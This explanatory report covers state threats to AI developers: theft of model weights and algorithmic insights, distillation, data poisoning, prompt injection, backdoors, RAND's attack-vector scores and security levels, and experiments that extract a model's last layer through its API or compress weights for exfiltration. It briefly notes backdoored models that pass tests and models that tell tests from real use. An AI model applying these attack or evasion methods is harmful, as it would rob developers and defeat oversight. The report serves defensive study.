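# Threats to AI models from state adversaries: hacking, manipulation and theft

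## What a state could want from an AI developer

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, develop large language models, which are computer programs that take in text and write text in reply. Hundreds of millions of people, as well as armies and intelligence services, use these models, so foreign governments are interested in the developers. A state adversary is a government, or a group working for or directed by one, that attacks an organisation in another country. It may try to steal a model, copy it from outside, read what its users write, or change how it behaves. What it can gain depends on what the developer holds.

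### The assets and where they sit

A language model consists mostly of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. The weights start out random. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a program has the model predict what comes next in a stretch of text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Repeating this over trillions of words occupies thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for weeks or months. The program saves snapshots of the weights to storage along the way, so copies of a half-finished model exist long before anyone outside the company hears of it.

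Pre-training yields a model that continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on scores for its own attempts, and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. If so, these techniques are among the most valuable things a rival could learn. They are part of a developer's algorithmic insights, its unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better. This knowledge is found in code, internal documents, records of failed experiments and people's heads. Stealing weights gives a thief only one model, whereas algorithmic insights would help a rival build the next one.

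Much of a developer's training data starts as public web pages, which any competitor can collect and anyone can add to. The expensive part is the data the developer buys, commissions from experts, generates with other models or selects from the collected web pages. It is stored by the developer or by the contractors who produced it.

To serve a finished model, the developer copies its weights to many machines, often in data centres that another firm owns. Customers of a closed model use it through a chat application or an API (an interface through which their software sends requests and receives answers), and never receive the weights. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but the chips have to calculate with the unencrypted numbers, so the weights are readable in the memory of every serving machine unless special hardware shields them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and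 colleagues, 2026) collected rankings from more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society. They ranked a government policy to deter nation-state theft or sabotage first, and the shielding of weights, code and data during use fourth. Gekker and two of his co-authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit if others adopt their recommendations.

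A state could also want the customer conversations that a developer accumulates by running its service. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. People paste contracts, source code, medical histories and drafts of official papers into these systems, and an intelligence service might value one ministry's chat logs more than the model itself. The logs are stored in fairly ordinary databases, and some developers use part of them for training.

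A deployed model's behaviour depends on its weights, the instructions the operator places before each conversation, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and any web page, document or email it reads while it works. An outsider can try to alter this behaviour, or can observe it through the API and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

### Theft and manipulation

Security engineers distinguish a loss of confidentiality, where someone reads or copies private information, from a loss of integrity, where someone changes something the owner relies on. Theft of weights, insights or chat logs is a loss of confidentiality. An attacker can compromise integrity by editing the weights, placing material in the training data to change the model's behaviour (data poisoning), or hiding instructions in a document so that the model acts against its user (prompt injection).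 The two kinds of loss need different defences. For example, strictly limiting what can leave the company's network does not stop the developer from collecting a harmful web page for its training data.

A developer may not notice that its model weights or research ideas have been stolen, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, which gives defenders a chance to spot a thief moving them out of the company's systems, a step called exfiltration. Theft of an idea is harder to detect because the idea fits on a few pages, and an employee who is allowed to open the document sets off no alarm by reading it. Distillation requires no break-in, since the requests arrive through the same interface that paying customers use.

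Manipulation can be even harder to detect. A programmer who suspects tampering in ordinary software can compare it with the source code, but nobody wrote a model's behaviour line by line, so there is no equivalent text to check. A developer can compute a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and check that every server runs the same file, which catches changes made after training. This doesn't catch tampering with the training data, because the official file then already contains the damage. A model may also have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that it shows only when a chosen trigger appears in its input, and still pass any test that doesn't include the trigger. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, which makes testing less reliable. Their concern is that tests will miss dangerous capabilities, but the same problem would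 affect a developer testing for sabotage.

Silence from AI developers therefore proves little. It fits a company that nobody has robbed as well as one that has not noticed.

### Motives

Saving money and time is the motive with the most public evidence. The US National Security Agency, the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI write in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that firms which distil American models on a large scale have much shorter development times and lower training costs. The White House science office was more guarded in an April 2026 memorandum quoted by Defense One (2026), which said the copied products "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost". A country short of chips has a stronger incentive to copy, because it gains more from skipping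 experiments that need a lot of computing. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, a Just Security article that argues for sanctions, cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis in which the United States controls about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 percent. The same shortage limits how widely such a country could run a stolen model.

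A private company has as much reason as a government to save money by copying a model, so proof that somebody did this does not show whether a state was involved.

Military and intelligence use is a motive more closely tied to governments. Just Security cites dozens of procurement contracts, documented by the Jamestown Foundation, in which the Chinese military bought systems built on DeepSeek's models. The contracts show that the military wants capable models and will buy them from domestic companies, but not that it ordered anyone to copy American ones. According to the article, commercial technology flows to the armed forces under China's policy of military-civil fusion, so a capability that a company extracts for its own reasons can still end up in a weapon or a surveillance system.

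An attacker may also want a model without its safeguards. A developer can refuse requests, close accounts and report users, but not when a copy is running on someone else's machines, and whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away. A distilled copy, which is trained on the original model's outputs, may also lack the original's restrictions. A copy becomes more attractive when the developer limits access to the model's capabilities. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), Anthropic was giving early access to Mythos, a model that rapidly finds vulnerabilities across computer networks, only to trusted organisations under a controlled programme. A foreign intelligence service outside that programme could use the weights to find vulnerabilities in the networks it targets.

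The remaining motives, influence and sabotage, depend on manipulation. A government that could shift what a popular chatbot says about a war would reach people who never open its state media. A government preparing for conflict might want an enemy's systems to fail at a chosen moment, or a rival's training run to go wrong unnoticed. American officials have written rules to guard against sabotage. In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. According to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft, it requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that neither a vendor nor an adversary can switch off, weaken or alter a system in use without the government's knowledge and agreement.

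### What intelligence agencies have published

Public assessments cover China's AI ambitions and Chinese hacking at length, but contain rather little about attacks on AI developers. The main American document is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), published in March. In the technology chapter, the agencies call China the most capable competitor in AI and write that it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. In the cyber chapter, they call China the most active and persistent threat to American government, private-sector and critical infrastructure networks. They also warn that North Korea places IT workers with false credentials inside unwitting companies, and that this insider access endangers even well-defended targets.

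The agencies never combine these points into a statement that foreign states are stealing from AI developers. Readers can reasonably infer it, since a state with that ambition and those hackers would be expected to look at the leading laboratories. The omission doesn't show that no such theft is happening, because the document is unclassified and the agencies offer policymakers more information in a classified setting.

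Other official warnings are similarly general. The law firm Steptoe summarises a video in which Roman Rozhavsky, head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, describes how foreign services now recruit insiders online, but he was speaking about American companies and government bodies at large. *Five Eyes Sounds Alarm Over AI Threat*, in International Business Times UK, reports a June 2026 public statement by the signals agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The statement is about attackers who use advanced models against governments and businesses, rather than attacks on the companies that make the models.

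At first, most statements specifically about AI developers came from policy offices in Washington. When the White House science office issued its April memorandum, its director, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States had evidence of industrial-scale distillation by foreign entities, "primarily in China". The Next Web noted that the accusation came three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. In June, NSPM-11 ordered senior officials to work with companies against the theft, copying or compromise of advanced models. Such an order is better evidence of what a government fears than that anyone has stolen, copied or compromised a model.

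In July, former officials went further before the House Intelligence Committee. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, on the priorities of China's Ministry of State Security: "you're looking at frontier model companies". Cilluffo and the other witnesses may well be right, but they no longer speak for any agency, and the article describes no specific intrusion. It also says the White House had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI comparable to its directives on quantum technology.

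The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI is the most specific of these documents. The agencies name six Chinese companies and list the American models that several of them copied. Their only claim about the state's role is that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory is about distillation throughout, so it is not evidence that anyone has stolen weights.

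### Whose adversary

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the American side, partly because American companies and agencies publish far more about attacks on them than their Chinese counterparts do. But "adversary" is a relative word. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence itself says that Beijing has long seen Washington as running a coordinated effort to contain China's rise, and Chinese developers regard themselves as targets too. In January 2025, days after its R1 model had made it famous, DeepSeek restricted new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks on its services. Anyone could download R1, so nobody needed to steal its weights, but DeepSeek's unpublished methods, its users' conversations and its chatbot's behaviour were as open to attack as any American company's.

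### Attribution and the three questions

Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an attack, usually stated with a level of confidence. Investigators start with traces such as the addresses of the machines involved, the code of any malicious software, account and payment details, working hours, and the choice of victims. They compare these with earlier operations and group similar ones under one name. To link a group to a government, they need further evidence, such as a mistake that exposes a real person, an intercepted message, or an inside source. Governments hold most of this further evidence and seldom release it, so outsiders often receive the conclusion without the proof. Attackers also make attribution harder by renting machines in third countries and borrowing each other's tools. The American agencies observe in their threat assessment that Russia often hides and denies its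 role.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American standard for analytic writing, defines "likely" and "probably" as a chance of roughly 55 to 80 percent, and "almost certainly" as 95 to 99 percent. State involvement also varies in degree. A government can tolerate an operation, know of it, pay for it, order it, or carry it out with its own officers, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. Even a confession leaves much uncertain. On 11 March 2026, a hacking group linked to Iran said that it had erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company and taken 50 terabytes of data. The agencies repeat both figures in the threat assessment, but only as the group's claims.

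Any case of this kind raises three separate questions: could it be done, was it done, and was a state behind it? Experiments and technical analysis can answer only the first, so corrupting a model in a laboratory shows only that it is possible. The second needs server logs, forensic work or court exhibits, and the third needs attribution. Nobody doubts that the distillation described in the September advisory was possible, because distillation is an everyday technique. The agencies state flatly that the six companies did it. On state involvement, they use only the words "likely" and "awareness". If they used "likely" in the directive's sense, they meant there was a better-than-even chance that Beijing knew. They do not say whether Beijing gave an order.

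## RAND's analysis of how model weights could be stolen

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from RAND, a non-profit research organisation in California, describes 38 methods attackers could use to steal model weights. It estimates how likely five grades of attacker are to succeed with each method, and sets out five matching levels of defence. This can help a developer judge whether a foreign government could steal its weights. The report mentions that at least one leading model of its time had already leaked, but it focuses on what attackers could do rather than on past attacks.

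The authors focus on weights because a thief who copies them gets the result of everything the developer spent. They cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They also think weights are easier to defend than most of a developer's other secrets, because the file is very large and most employees don't need full read access to do their jobs. They do not analyze tampering, so they leave out poisoned training data and consider prompt injection only where it helps a thief run code.

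### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND calls each method an attack vector. Most vectors are single steps, and a thief would usually have to combine several. For example, an attacker might trick an engineer into revealing a password, use the engineer's account to reach a more powerful one, find the server that holds the weights, and then move terabytes out without setting off an alarm.

RAND included an attack vector if it found evidence that someone had used it in a real attack on a digital system. It also included vectors that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few advanced state techniques that several experts vouched for without public evidence. It sorted the 38 vectors into nine categories.

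Two categories cover common hacking methods. An attacker can exploit a software flaw to run unauthorised code on the developer's machines. The attackers in Operation Triangulation used four previously unknown flaws to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company. An attacker can also log in with an employee's credentials. In 2022 an intruder got into Uber's systems by spearphishing (sending a deceptive message tailored to its recipient) and used similar deception to get past the second login check.

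Two more categories of attack involve the access control system, which decides who may open what. An attacker can undermine the system itself, as the CIA and German intelligence did when they secretly owned Crypto AG and weakened the encryption in the devices it sold. Or an attacker can bypass the system by finding an unguarded copy of the data. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and backups of employees' computers, through an access token that granted more access than its creator intended. At an AI developer, an unguarded copy of the weights might be a snapshot left over from training or a file that a researcher meant to delete.

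Five attack vectors apply only to AI systems. Three of them are ways for an attacker to run code, often through the machine-learning software that developers assemble quickly from many outside components. One of these was used against MathGPT, an application that used GPT-3 to turn users' questions into computer code. An attacker typed instructions that made it produce and run code the attacker chose. The other two, model extraction and distillation, use a model's answers and don't require a break-in.

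Three vectors reach data or networks that their owner believes are closed, such as computers with no internet connection. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that had reached such computers on USB devices over 15 years, and it suspected that states were behind all of them. Seven vectors involve physical access, from planting a small device to a military takeover of the site. Some of the equipment is cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

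The last two categories are suppliers and people. Thieves who wanted customer data from the American retailer Target first broke into its heating and ventilation contractor, then used the contractor's access to Target's network. Nevo and colleagues list the case under stolen credentials, but it illustrates the supplier route just as well. The vectors that rely on people include bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. American agencies warn about North Korean IT workers who get hired using false credentials.

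### Five grades of operation

The authors grade attackers by operational capacity, meaning the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
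| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The budgets understate a state's capabilities because an intelligence agency also has legal cover, the ability to intercept communications, and tools it paid for in earlier operations and can reuse at little cost.

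One agency can run operations of different grades. RAND estimates that each of the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few that matter most to them. For scale, it cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The grade of an attack therefore doesn't identify the attacker. A government can send the same crude phishing emails as an amateur, and a rich criminal group could hire a large and skilled team.

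Insiders are hard to place on the scale because a disgruntled researcher has little money and perhaps no hacking skill, but already has access that outsiders would spend months trying to get. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate.

### The estimated chances of success

RAND scored every vector from 1 to 5 for each grade of operation, with each score standing for a range of probabilities. The table below shows ten of the 38 rows, with the ranges in place of the scores.

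| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving employees) | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Finding less secure copies of the data | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% |
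| Compromising the machine-learning supply chain | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Digital access to networks cut off from the internet | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Bribes and cooperation | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Model extraction | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
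| Military takeover | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% |

The second row covers zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor has not yet found or fixed, so keeping software up to date gives no protection. Nevo and colleagues report market prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the product. An OC1 amateur with $1,000 and a few days can't buy one and is unlikely to find one, so the estimated chance of success is in the lowest range. An OC2 hacker can just afford the cheapest, or might find one in a few weeks, and has a 20 to 40 percent chance. Ten OC3 professionals with $1 million and several months can look for one or buy one, and have a 60 to 80 percent chance. For both state grades, the chance exceeds 80 percent. The market prices make this pattern plausible, but Nevo and colleagues did not calculate the scores from them.

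OC4 and OC5 look identical in that row because both have reached the top of the scale. They differ in the next row, which covers a steady supply of zero-days. A state can use the law to obtain such a supply. China, for example, requires people who discover these flaws to tell the government before they tell the vendor. The United States has an official process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for use. The number of zero-days matters because monitoring software and an extra barrier or two may stop an intruder who has two, but probably not one who has 50.

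These percentages are expert judgements, not measured frequencies. Each is the estimated chance that one operation of a given grade could carry out one kind of attack against an average technology company with only basic, widely available security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. A figure of over 80 percent is therefore not the chance that a state could steal a model. A theft that needed three independent steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success, would succeed about 34 percent of the time.

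An agency that can run 100 operations a year does not need a high chance of success in each. If ten independent attempts each had a 20 percent chance, at least one would succeed 89 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and a defender who catches one may close the route.

Across the whole table, OC5 operations get the top range for 20 of the 38 vectors, and amateurs get the bottom range for 28. Nine vectors, including armed break-ins and reading data from equipment's electromagnetic signals, are in the bottom range for everyone below OC4 but not for the strongest state operations. RAND counts eight such vectors in the report's text and "about a dozen" in its summary. A company that worries only about criminals could reasonably ignore these attacks, but it would then have no defence against them if a state targeted it.

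### How far to trust the scores

The scores depend heavily on interviews. RAND (2024) lists 32 interviewees in the methods chapter, though the conclusion says 31. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government information security specialists, six prominent security industry figures, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers, and two experts on insider threats. RAND asked the experts for estimates, circulated tentative scores for criticism, and then held workshops where they could debate in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Because some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, RAND based the scores on what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average.

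The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about the three weaker grades. They disagreed more about OC4 and OC5, and about physical access, supply chains and the recruitment of people, so the estimates for states are the least settled in the table. Several national security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they know about never become public. That knowledge is a good reason to take their opinions seriously, but outsiders can't check them because the evidence is secret.

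Nevo and colleagues disregarded any score that existing evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a group could not do something it had already done. This rule is sensible, but it mostly excludes scores that are too low, because a single documented attack can refute the claim that something is infeasible, while hardly any public evidence could refute the claim that a secretive state is able to do it. That may have pushed some scores up. Nevo and colleagues think the larger danger is that they underestimated the threat, because states probably have methods that none of the experts they consulted had heard of, and the known cases are only those that somebody detected.

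The evidence is also limited because nearly all the precedents come from other industries. The authors acknowledge that real attacks on AI infrastructure were still scarce when they wrote. The break-ins at Uber and Target show that the techniques work against large companies, but not how often they fail, because failed attacks rarely make the news. Many of the thieves in these examples wanted passwords or customer records, which are far easier to copy out unnoticed than terabytes of weights. A developer with better security than the average company the authors assumed should face lower odds than the table gives, at least on the digital routes.

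Dan Lahav, one of the authors, has a commercial interest in the subject. He worked for Pattern Labs when the analysis appeared, and *Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's web summary of the analysis, names him as chief executive of Irregular, whose business is security assessments. The other authors worked for RAND, which paid for the study with gifts from its supporters. RAND's June 2024 revision only added acknowledgements, corrected the formatting and extended the appendix on attack vectors.

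### What the security levels demand

Each security level is numbered to match the grade of operation it is meant to stop. SL1 and SL2 consist mainly of good practice that any technology company could adopt, such as prompt software updates, two-step logins and encrypted storage. The requirements are much more demanding from SL3 onwards.

SL3 is designed to defend against criminal syndicates and insiders. The developer keeps its weights in a few tightly managed places on dedicated machines. Employees who need the weights work through software that lets them use the model but makes the weights difficult to copy, and more than one person must approve sensitive actions. The developer also runs a programme to detect insider threats, and it pays an elite outside team, which has access to its code and designs, to attempt break-ins. An intruder has to defeat two independent layers of security.

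SL4 is meant to protect against standard operations by leading states. Such attackers may hold many zero-days, so the developer can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. One measure is specialised hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. At one megabit per second, a terabyte would take about three months to get out, though a thief who could compress the weights would need less time. Another measure is confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield the weights while they are in use. The developer must also bar staff from bringing devices near the weights, vet investors and occasionally test employees' integrity. SL4 raises the number of independent security layers to four.

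For SL5, RAND requires only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system would stop most top-priority state operations. Except for copies in production use, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, and nobody may enter the site unsupervised. Software and hardware come from the company itself or an extremely reliable source. The model takes the same time to process every request, so that attackers can't learn anything from its timing. The number of security layers increases to eight, and the protection matches US requirements for the country's most closely held secrets.

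Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and gave five years as an example of how long the necessary measures might take. They gave no schedule to support that figure, but they did explain the difficulties. A commercial model has to answer requests from the internet, which conflicts with isolating it. To do both, a developer would need a device that holds the weights and releases only the model's answers, much as existing security hardware uses an encryption key without revealing it. They recommended developing such devices for AI. They also expected that data centres would need redesigning and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies, and they doubted that this work would begin unless someone pressed for it.

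The experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. They were similarly divided over limits on the flow of data out of the system. RAND offers the levels as a planning aid and warns against treating them as a formal standard. Even if a developer implemented every SL4 measure, the only evidence that this would keep a state out would be the opinion of a group of experts.

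### Why an idea is harder to protect than a file

A developer that protected its weights perfectly could still lose the knowledge of how it made them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to this knowledge, which it calls algorithmic insights. These are non-public methods for designing and training a model, improving it after training, and running it efficiently.

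To show what such knowledge is worth, RAND cites research on language models which found that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That is a factor of about 2.8 per year (2 to the power of 12/8), which RAND rounds to three. Two years contain three halvings, so a rival whose methods were two years behind could, by obtaining everything it lacked, reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing. A training run that would have cost it $200 million would then cost $25 million.

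That example is close to an upper limit. The measured gain comes from the whole field, including published techniques, so a single stolen secret would usually save much less. The trend may also have changed since 2023. A thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a training method, and the advantage lasts only until others discover the same method.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use China's DeepSeek to show how better algorithms can make up for scarce hardware, and do not present it as a case of stolen insights. They credit algorithmic innovations, including distillation, with part of the company's success in matching leading American models on several benchmarks with far less computing. The value of these methods is hard to measure. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model, but that figure leaves out earlier research and experiments,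 and outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

RAND also considers what would have happened if an adversary had learned the method of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The adversary could have used the method to make all its later models more useful, though it would not have gained a model to run.

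Workshop participants said that ideas can leak easily, and that someone could give away even the central mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. One training recipe may be in code, documents and people's memories, which each need different protection. Many engineers need to know a technique to use it. Competitors can also work out some ideas from a finished product without stealing anything.

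Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors against insights. The experts they consulted rated the human routes as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, including amateurs, but the 2024 table gives amateurs the lowest range for all five human intelligence vectors. Part of the difference may come from the method, since the later experts gave yes-or-no ratings that the researchers combined into a five-point scale. The difference also makes sense because it is hard to persuade an employee to smuggle out terabytes of weights, whereas an employee may give away an idea at a conference without noticing.

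RAND's analysis proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for protecting the methods behind a model. They add to the protection of the weights, because the weights can reveal some of those methods. The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means that each employee learns only the part of a secret that the job requires, and fewer people know all of it. ISL1 and ISL2 are again mostly good practice. At ISL3, a company formally classifies its information, divides its network and looks for insider threats. ISL4 and ISL5 may involve isolated buildings with shielding against electronic eavesdropping, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of this might be impossible without government support.

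Unlike locking a server, keeping research in strict compartments could slow the work that produces the secrets, because researchers improve models partly by discussing each other's results. RAND therefore leaves each developer to decide which ideas to compartmentalize, and accepts that a company might reasonably choose a high security level for its weights and a much lower one for its methods.

### Estimates made before AI systems could find flaws themselves

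Nevo and colleagues warned in 2024 that their scores described feasibility at the time of writing. They marked seven of the 38 vectors as likely to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and the five attacks specific to AI. They also suspected that language models would soon help attackers write tailored phishing messages. They did not mark the discovery of zero-days, but vulnerability-finding models such as Anthropic's Mythos are now directly relevant to the zero-day rows of the table.

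If a single hacker can use a model to do work that once took ten professionals several months, the low figures for OC1 and OC2 in those rows are out of date. The grades would also become harder to apply, because they define an attacker largely by headcount and budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not resolve this problem, because they kept the same five grades in 2026 and held their main workshop in May 2025.

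Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers exploit them. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on who gets access to the best models and how quickly fixes reach every machine, and neither RAND study estimates this. The figures for bribery, extortion and planted employees are probably less out of date, since those attacks depend much less on software flaws.

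## Experiments on extracting a model's parameters

RAND's scores are expert opinions, but researchers have tested some ways of stealing a model's weights, or parameters, on real models and devices. Depending on the experiment, the assumed attacker is a paying customer, an intruder already inside the developer's servers, or a dishonest chip maker.

### Recovering one layer through an API

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes the first attack to extract precise information about the parameters of a commercial language model. Using a paying customer's access to the API, the attack recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in fees. OpenAI has since retired both models, and the affected providers have changed their APIs, so the attack is now mostly of historical interest.

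To choose its next token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix, W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The length of the hidden vector is the model's width, which is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Computing 32,000 scores from only 4,096 numbers creates a pattern in the scores that an outsider can find.

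Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four words, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). If a prompt produces the hidden vector (1, 2), the fourth word's score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. Three prompts might give these scores:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Word A | Word B | Word C | Word D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
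| Third | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The attacker sees only the scores, but can notice that the third row is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two rows. The table's rank is the largest number of rows that can be picked so that none is a mixture of the others, and it cannot exceed the width. Here the rank is 2, so the attacker has learned that the width is 2 without seeing W or any hidden vector.

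With a real model, the number of prompts must exceed the model's width. Computers also round numbers, so no row is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to the table. These values are large for real directions and drop sharply for those that come only from rounding. For Pythia-1.4B, an openly available model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after the 2,047th value. The method was off by at most one for five of the six open models tested. It estimated the width of the sixth, GPT-2 Small, as 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 directions.

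The same calculation recovers W, but only up to a linear transformation. In the toy case, the attacker could use the first two prompts' scores as a substitute for W, with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). This substitute is the true W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix. With hidden vectors changed to match, it produces the same scores, so the attacker could not determine from any number of outputs which version the model uses.

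Commercial APIs did not return the full list of scores, but some showed customers the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let them raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the full list by combining these two features over many requests. OpenAI gave them permission to try this on five models and confirmed that the widths they found were correct.

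| OpenAI model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

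OpenAI asked the team not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same leak and, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, using queries that cost less than $1,000.

Knowing a model's width helps a rival guess its total size, but the last layer is only a small part of the model. In the LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, the last layer, W, holds 32,000 × 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million, roughly 2 percent of the total. In the 65-billion version it is 0.4 percent. Nobody can run a model from its last layer alone, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers before it. The last layer only multiplies and adds, so linear algebra can largely undo it, but the earlier layers also apply non-linear functions. Previous attacks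 had recovered whole networks, but only small ones of a simpler type.

The researchers warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests several such changes, including removing the option to adjust scores, replacing it with a list of banned tokens, and refusing requests that both adjust scores and ask for probabilities. The last of these would make the attack about ten times as expensive. All of them limit customers who use these features legitimately. Hiding the probabilities alone is not enough, because an attacker who can adjust scores can still work out the probabilities from the tokens the model outputs, though this takes more queries.

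Any scores that a provider still reveals can leak other information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes tests that used only a model's top 20 scores to predict, with better-than-chance accuracy, details of the input that the question had not asked about. This threatens the confidentiality of users' data rather than the weights.

### Shrinking the weights before smuggling them out

An intruder on a developer's server can read the weights directly, but still has to get them out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the intruder already has the unencrypted weights on an inference server, a machine that runs the model for customers. It also assumes that the intruder can't plug in a USB drive and that the defender inspects outgoing traffic, so the stolen data must leave inside normal-looking answers to fake customer accounts.

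A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At one gigabit per second, an intruder could copy it out in about 4.4 hours. If the intruder could send only one megabit per second without attracting attention, the transfer would take 185 days.

Compressing the model shortens this time. Developers already compress models by a factor of two or even four to save memory, but they need the smaller version to work well immediately. A thief can compress it more, because he can accept a damaged model and repair it later. Brown and colleagues replaced small groups of weights with the closest match from a limited list of typical groups, then trained the damaged model further. They tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

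| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
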